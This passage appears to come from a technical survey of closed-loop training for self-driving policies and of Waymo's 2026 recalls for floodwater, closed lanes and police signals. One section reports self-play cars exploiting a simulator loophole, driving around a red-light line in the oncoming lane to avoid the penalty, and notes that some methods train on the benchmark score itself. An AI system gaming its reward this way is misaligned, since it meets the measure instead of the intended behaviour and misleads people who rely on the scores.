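This change can replace the quadratic growth in cost with linear growth. Let $\epsilon$ now be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches, averaged over the drive. Let $u$ be the recoverability parameter, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Imagine a series of drives. The expert controls every step of the first drive. In the next one the policy controls step 1 and the expert the rest, then the policy controls steps 1 and 2, and so on until it controls all $T$ steps. Neighbouring drives differ only in who acts at a single step, so each extra step under the policy adds at most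 $u$ times the probability of a disagreement there. Adding up all $T$ steps gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\le u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

The theorem that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved for DAgger in 2011 adds a constant because training lasts for a finite number of rounds.

The earlier one-minute drive had 600 steps and an error rate of 0.001. If the car needs 20 steps to recover from an error, the bound is $20\times600\times0.001=12$, compared with 360 for plain cloning. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is 360 again. The guarantee is useful only for errors that the car can recover from. It also requires a policy that can match the expert in the new states.

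Labelling states that only the policy reached is the hard part. A driving log has no labels for them, and a person would have to judge how to steer a car they aren't controlling. In simulation, the expert is usually a program that reads the exact position of every road user. It can label any number of states, but it may brake for a cyclist hidden behind a van, and the policy then learns to brake for no visible reason.

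### A better driver can be a worse teacher

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a program gives useful corrections. They used SimLingo, an end-to-end model that drives in CARLA with one front camera. About 80% of its failed Bench2Drive routes involved a collision, but its training data contained few near-collisions. The expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that succeeds on 92% of Bench2Drive routes. They let SimLingo drive until it crashed, then simulated the plans PDM-Lite would have followed from the moments before the crash. About 30% of those plans still led to a collision.

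PDM-Lite keeps to a fixed path and brakes fully when it predicts a collision, which fails if the car can't stop in time. The RoG-DAgger expert also considers paths shifted to one side and, at junctions, continuing at a quarter or half of its current speed. It simulates each option and keeps those without a collision.

The same simulation determines when the expert takes over. The policy stays in control as long as ordinary emergency braking would still prevent the crash. The expert takes over when only a new path or speed would prevent it, so the policy gets examples from close to the last moment when the crash can be avoided. The expert plans only around road users within the camera's field of view.

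The team collected about 51,000 examples, or about 43 minutes of driving at 20 frames per second, and mixed them with SimLingo's original data. Longest6 v2, shown in the table, is another CARLA benchmark, with routes about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's.

| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success (%) | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3 | 22 |
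| SimLingo after DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.9 | 66.7 | – |
| SimLingo after RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 73.5 | 44 |
| RoG-DAgger's expert | 93.4 | 81.8 | 55 |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3 | 73 |

RoG-DAgger raised the success rate by six percentage points, or about 14 of 220 routes. DAgger with PDM-Lite left it almost unchanged, even though PDM-Lite drives better than RoG-DAgger's expert. However, the two versions also differed in when the expert took over. When Zhong and colleagues trained only on examples from after the takeover, the success rate was 68.0%, so the moments before a crash seem to matter most.

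The score doubled on the long routes, as one would expect if the policy made fewer compounding errors. But penalties also accumulate along a route, which magnifies differences on longer ones. The team had also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, which could have affected the score, although early tests showed comparable performance.

### Using the human's path as the correction

A recording can replace the expert if the policy stays fairly close to it. Yadav and colleagues applied this to models that predict the ego vehicle's trajectory. The model predicts six seconds of driving from a recorded scene. The simulation moves the car along the first two seconds of that prediction while the other traffic follows its recorded paths, and the model then predicts again from the car's new position. Training compares every prediction with the rest of the human's path, so the model learns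 to steer back towards it.

Neural networks are usually trained by tracing an error back through all the calculations that produced it. In closed-loop training, this would let the model reduce a later error by changing an earlier prediction so that the car arrives somewhere easier to predict from. Yadav and colleagues block this path, so the model has to learn to predict from whatever position the car is in. Without the block, models had their lowest collision rate at exactly the replanning interval used in training. Models trained with the block also worked well at shorter intervals, so engineers can replan less often in training, which takes less compute, and more often on the road.

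The table shows results on three datasets for models that replanned every half second. Open-loop training is the usual method, in which the model makes one prediction per recorded scene.

| Dataset | Collisions, open-loop training (%) | Collisions, closed-loop training (%) | Off road, open-loop training (%) | Off road, closed-loop training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
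| DeepScenario | 4.5 | 2.9 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 15.1 |

With a single six-second prediction and no replanning, open-loop and closed-loop training gave similar results. More frequent replanning made both policies worse, but the one trained in closed loop worsened less. On nuScenes, replanning every half second instead of every two seconds raised collisions from 2.4% to 3.1% after closed-loop training and from 2.5% to 4.0% after open-loop training. A policy's own error becomes part of its next input, whereas new observations replace a wrong forecast of another car.

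This method needs no expert program, but the replayed traffic never responds to the ego vehicle. The team tried to fix this by letting the model move the other vehicles too. To keep their paths plausible, the team gave the model each vehicle's recorded destination, but the vehicles then mostly repeated their recorded motion.

### Rewarding a whole drive

Matching one human path is stricter than necessary, since many other paths would be just as good. Adversarial imitation instead trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's simulated driving from human recordings. Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability it assigns to a human having taken action $a$ in state $s$. The policy can then be rewarded with $\log D(s,a)$ at each step, which is about $-0.1$ when $D(s,a) = 0.9$ and $-2.3$ when $D(s,a) = 0.1$. These rewards are summed over the drive, so an action also lowers the total if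 it leads to states that humans rarely visit.

Waymo researchers applied adversarial imitation to dense city traffic in 2022. Their hierarchical planner chose a route at one level and drove along it at another, and they combined the adversarial signal with behaviour cloning. This signal doesn't require an expert to label the new states, but it measures only how closely the driving resembles human driving, so it can penalise a safe swerve because people rarely swerve. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024) compares adversarial with ordinary supervised training in closed loop for simulated highway traffic, and identifies combinations of closed-loop methods as promising.

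Another Waymo team, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward that discouraged collisions and leaving the road. This helped most in the hardest scenes, where there were few good examples to imitate.

Researchers now often use such a reward in a second training stage. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the reinforcement learning version as a search for

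$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for a sampled drive $\tau$, and $\Omega$ typically measures how far the policy has moved from the original imitation policy. A large $\lambda$ preserves human habits but limits improvement, as in offline reinforcement learning. The difference is that the policy can now try an action in simulation and find out that it was overvalued.

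Some methods replace the reward with comparisons between two trajectories for the same scene. TakeAD, for example, builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the policy. Yang and colleagues note that a policy learns little from pairs that don't involve a real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

### Self-play

In 2023, *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* reported that many popular reinforcement learning algorithms could not drive satisfactorily. Self-play has since produced much better results, using far more training experience. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation, and each copy learns from a reward. The policy needs maps but no recordings of human driving.

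GIGAFLOW (2025), the self-play planner from the nuPlan comparison, trained on about 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long test where the traffic consisted of its own copies. It scored 92 to 99 on three CARLA benchmarks, but it had trained on CARLA's maps, so those scores are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar scenes.

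Sisask and colleagues followed the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. They placed 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square and gave each its own random reward weights. Vehicles with a low collision weight drove recklessly, so the others learned to cope with reckless drivers. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. For testing, the team set the weights to their highest values.

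The network that was better at avoiding collisions trained on 57 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. It scored only 17 to 29 on the CARLA benchmarks. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians at rates similar to GIGAFLOW's, but it often ran red lights, failed to stop at stop signs and left its route. The network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not been trained on CARLA's maps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

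Self-play also needs varied maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports at-fault collision rates in traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model. Without human data, the rate fell from 42.8% after training on 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, so the benefit had levelled off.

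### Self-play for camera-based models

These policies receive exact object positions, but an end-to-end model needs images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and lanes as strips. It can process 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor. Reinforcement learning with a large image-based network was still too slow, so the team combined self-play with DAgger.

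They first trained a small teacher that receives exact positions, using reinforcement learning for 25 billion steps in scenes from nuPlan. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that is about 79 years of driving. The teacher then trained a student, DrivoR, the camera model from the earlier NAVSIM tests, using a method called DAgger. The student drove all the cars in the simulator. At each state, the teacher drove on from there in a copy of the scene, and its trajectory became the student's target. This stage took 150 million steps, or about half a year of driving. In a test with a smaller network, DAgger passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning.

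Finally, the team retrained only the part of DrivoR that processes images, using real camera images and matching box drawings. The table compares the result with cloned versions on HUGSIM in closed loop and on the second version of NAVSIM. HUGSIM's extreme scenes contain the most aggressive traffic.

| Model | HUGSIM, average | HUGSIM, extreme scenes | NAVSIM, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, cloned | 35.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
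| DrivoR, cloned with extra recovery data | 38.1 | 25.8 | 54.7 |
| DrivoR, self-play | 38.5 | 21.6 | 50.1 |
| Single-trajectory DrivoR, cloned | 20.7 | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| Single-trajectory DrivoR, self-play | 33.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 |

Self-play helped the single-trajectory model most. For the full DrivoR, which chooses among 64 trajectories, extra recovery data worked nearly as well as self-play on HUGSIM and better than self-play on NAVSIM. Rowe and colleagues point out that the procedure that produced this data selected trajectories with high NAVSIM scores. That would help on NAVSIM but doesn't obviously explain the HUGSIM result.

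The cloned model did better in the extreme scenes. The team found that it tended to drive fast enough to escape cars trying to hit it, while the self-play model gave way and got stuck. Across all scenes, the average speed at collision was 1.95 m/s for the self-play model and 5.27 m/s for the cloned model, so the self-play model's crashes were probably less severe.

Most of the improvement came from letting the model drive even one car during training. With the single-trajectory model, cloning the teacher scored 18.6 on HUGSIM, DAgger with one learning car scored 30.1, and DAgger with the student controlling every car scored 33.2.

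### Unfamiliar scenarios in Fail2Drive

Exposing a policy to its own mistakes during training should protect it against policy-induced shift, but doesn't necessarily prepare it for new objects or situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this in CARLA with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar feature, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign. The benchmark's rules forbid training on these scenarios.

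Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, and the unfamiliar features reduced their success rate by an average of 22.8%. The table shows the four strongest models and the result Zhong and colleagues later reported for RoG-DAgger.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes (%) | Success, changed routes (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
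| SimLingo after RoG-DAgger | One camera | 80.0 | 66.0 | 17.5 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |

Closed-loop training raised SimLingo's success rate by 11 points on the changed routes and by less than one on the familiar ones. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, the retrained model slowed and stopped, whereas SimLingo often drove into them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that practicing from moments just before its own crashes taught the model to brake for any blocked path. This explanation is plausible, but they tested the parts of their method separately only on Bench2Drive, so some of the gain could come from the newer language model.

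A 17.5% loss is still substantial, and the other models' failures show how narrow learned reactions can be. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a construction site but 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones. Poor perception can't explain this, because the model was given the exact position of every object. A wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, also reduced the scores of the four strongest original models from about 100 to 0. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it had lidar.

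The models performed much better when they only had to slow for an unfamiliar object ahead. Their combined driving and success score fell by 7% in those scenarios, compared with 54% in scenarios that required rarely demonstrated behaviour, such as following pedestrians walking in the lane.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested neither a self-play policy nor a separate planner with a learned prediction model, so their results can't show which handles the shift to novel scenes better. A rule-based driver given exact positions succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, but the team had extended its rules for those routes.

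### Problems that come from the simulator

Closed-loop training fills gaps in the driving log with simulated experience, but the policy can learn bad behaviour from the simulator's faults. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used, a red light is a line across the lane entering a junction, and a car loses reward for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined in CARLA. The rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

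A penalty for driving through the junction on red could remove the loophole. Other rules are harder to turn into a reward, and the team has not found a general way to determine whether a car gave way at a stop line. Using the test score as the reward causes another problem. Yang and colleagues note that some methods train directly on NAVSIM's score, so a high NAVSIM score is weaker evidence that those methods drive well in general.

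A policy trained in simulated traffic can also learn conventions that people don't follow. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, both controlled by the same policy. There were no collisions, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line changed who gave way in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid crashes with other cars it controlled without learning who has priority, and a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. In CARLA, where other software controlled the traffic, the policy's car sometimes met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both stopped and stayed there.

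*SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and addresses it by rewarding the policy for resembling a model trained on human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues instead add a small set of human demonstrations to self-play. With 100 training maps, half an hour of demonstrations reduced at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours reduced them only to 21.8%. These collisions were with simulated cars, so the results don't show whether people would find the policy easier to predict.

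Pedestrians and cyclists are even less realistic. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW moves them with the same vehicle dynamics as cars, and Rowe and colleagues replay them from the log. SHRED gives each type of road user its own dynamics, goals and rewards.

For end-to-end models, the difference between rendered and real images can cancel the benefit of closed-loop training. The single-trajectory DrivoR scored 33.2 on HUGSIM after self-play. Without the training step that makes real images produce the same internal features as box drawings, it scored only 18.5, no better than the version trained by cloning. The box drawings also can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, so a policy can't learn to recognise these hazards from them.

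## Unfamiliar situations in driverless fleets

Driverless taxis encounter hazards that simulators tend to leave out, such as floodwater, misplaced traffic cones and police officers directing traffic by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Alphabet's Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week in the United States. In 2026 it issued four recalls because its cars had handled such hazards badly.

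Waymo owns all the recalled cars, so it carries out a recall by changing the fleet's software or where and when the cars drive. The company must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowing for floodwater on faster roads, but not stopping | 1 |
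| June | 3,871 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | 13 |
| November | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 |
| November | 4,488 | Moving off against an officer's stop signal | 1 |

Press reports give different vehicle counts for the November recalls. Rivers (2026) cites the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and gives 4,488. The Machine Record, an incident database, mentions a report of 3,871, which is the June figure and may have been carried over by mistake.

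### What the recall reports reveal about the design

Waymo's recall reports give far less detail about its system's design than NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo-R1. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the construction zones, Waymo names its entire fifth-generation driving system as the component involved and leaves the cause field blank. It also mentions recognising construction zones, prioritising some hazards over others, and remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance. In an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it designed the system with features to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

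Either kind of design could perform these functions. An explicit planner can prioritise hazards through the weights in its cost function, and an end-to-end model can learn to do so from examples. Waymo doesn't disclose in these reports whether a separate model predicts traffic, whether a planner compares candidate trajectories, or whether a separate check can reject the chosen trajectory. An outsider therefore can't replay a planning cycle with one quantity changed. At best, an outsider can use the reports to narrow a failure down to detection, prediction, the choice of action or the operating limits (the roads, weather and times in which Waymo lets its cars drive).

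### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at a lower speed. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

The car had evidently seen the water, so the failure came later. Waymo's description fits two explanations. The car may have underestimated the chance that the water was too deep, or it may have weighed the possible outcomes wrongly. Suppose that stopping has a penalty of 5, and driving on slowly has a penalty of 1 if the water is shallow and 100 if it is too deep. If $p$ is the probability that it is too deep, driving on has an expected penalty of $1+99p$, so stopping is better when $p$ is above about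 0.04. A car that estimates $p$ at 0.02 will drive on. A car that correctly estimates $p$ at 0.3 will also drive on if it assigns stopping a penalty of 40, perhaps because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. This first remedy addressed neither fault. NHTSA noted in its reply that the final remedy was still being developed and that Waymo would have to file an amended report.

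These limits may not have been enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

### Closed lanes, before and after a software fix

The June recall covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, which suggests a detection failure. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

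The second cause would be a fault in the choice of action. If a stationary car blocks the lane ahead and the coned-off lane beside it looks empty, a planner that penalizes passing close to the car much more than crossing a line of cones will choose the closed lane. A better traffic forecast wouldn't change that decision, and might support it by correctly showing nobody moving in the closed lane.

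Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and began updating the software on 16 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car if it detected that it might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June. Waymo doesn't say whether it changed the priority by adjusting a cost weight or by retraining a learned policy.

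The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, attributes the first eight to a failure to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, which again suggests a detection problem. The article also reports that a car could continue at high speed after entering a closed lane, although the June remedy had included slowing down in suspected construction zones.

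On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

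The new incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. The published counts don't include freeway miles driven, so the incident rate may have fallen. The recalls also cover different equipment, since the June recall applied only to the fifth-generation system and the November recalls include the sixth.

Of the 13 entries in the June recall, 12 happened on two days. When thousands of cars run the same software, a single confusing closure can mislead several of them before anyone intervenes. Human drivers also make mistakes at closures, but a hundred of them are unlikely to all misread one in the same way.

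### A traffic break and a hidden officer

One of the incidents behind the California ban involved a traffic break rather than a construction zone. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. On 6 November, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were carrying out this manoeuvre, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

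A prediction error could plausibly have contributed. If a model treats the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle that keeps changing lanes, it may forecast a gap each time the car moves to one side. The forecast could also have been accurate, and the system could have tried to pass because it didn't recognize the weaving as an instruction to stay behind. The public accounts don't establish which explanation is correct.

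The second November recall, a clearer case, followed a collision in May. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and the car recognised the signal and stopped. According to Tiền Phong, crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that the system did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was temporarily out of sight.

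This was a failure of memory between detection and the choice of action. The instruction still applied at the junction, but the car could no longer observe it. Research planners such as DTPP and DIPP could fail in the same way, because they receive only two seconds of past motion. An officer hidden for three seconds would disappear from their input. Waymo hasn't said in the recall how much of the past its system takes into account.

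Prediction may also have contributed to the collision, because a cautious forecast would allow for a vehicle behind the obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

An earlier recall had a similar pattern. In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars could stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update for this problem had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

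None of these accounts gives a wrong forecast of another road user's motion as a cause. That doesn't rule one out, because the descriptions are short and Waymo wrote most of them. But the failures Waymo describes mostly concern what a sign, a cone or a gesture means and how the car should respond.

### Restricting where the cars drive

An operator can restrict its cars before it understands why they failed. Staff can use a weather warning or a list of planned roadworks to keep a car away from an unfamiliar scene, so the car doesn't have to recognise the scene itself, as it would with ensemble detection methods. Restrictions also take effect quickly. Waymo changed its fleet's limits on the day of the April flood, whereas the software update for construction zones began four weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

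The weakness is that someone has to know about the hazard in advance. A map can include a closure planned for next Tuesday, but not a traffic break that the police started two minutes ago. The November incidents show how a partial limit can fail. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. Waymo added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

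Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is more reliable, but it makes the service less useful and sends them onto surface streets, which also have roadworks and police officers. It also slows learning, because the fleet no longer encounters the situations it must learn to handle. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which avoids part of this slowdown. The DMV will lift its ban once Waymo shows that its corrective action works, including that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

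### Crash rates

Waymo's overall crash figures are much better than its recalls might suggest. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In May, the Los Angeles Times reported that, according to Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that refers to the rate per mile, it means about 92% fewer such crashes.

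Waymo produced both figures and chose which human drivers to compare itself with. That choice matters because the fleet drives only within its operating limits. If it stops during a flood while people keep driving, the most dangerous miles count only towards the human total. A fair comparison would cover the same roads in the same conditions. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable.

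The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road. The analysis is independent of Waymo, though a falling rate shows only how the company compares with its own past.

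A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly at closed lanes, because unfamiliar situations make up a tiny share of all driving. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves such a situation and carries 100 times the usual crash risk. These miles would raise the overall crash rate by only about 0.1%. An increase that small would be hard to detect in an average over millions of miles, even though the added risk could matter a great deal to a road crew working in a closed lane.

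Most of the behaviour that led to recalls also does not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, but this is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had an independent one-in-five chance of a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of no collisions in 11 entries.

### Why the fleets don't settle the comparison of designs

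All four recalls come from one company, so they can't be used to compare a learned policy with a planner that uses a prediction model. Adding a second company wouldn't be enough, because operators differ in their sensors, maps, remote assistance, cities and operating limits, any of which could affect the crash rate more than the method of choosing a trajectory does. Operators are also at different stages of deployment. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, when it had almost no driving record to compare with Waymo's 170 million miles.

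Counting recalls would also be misleading. A company issues a recall when it decides, often after discussions with a regulator, that a pattern of incidents amounts to a safety defect. A company that drives more miles, records more of them and files more readily will have more recalls, even if its cars drive better. To isolate the effect of the design, an operator would have to change only the part that chooses the trajectory and run both versions on the same roads with the same sensors and limits. Look did this in simulation by replacing UniAD's planner and keeping its perception.
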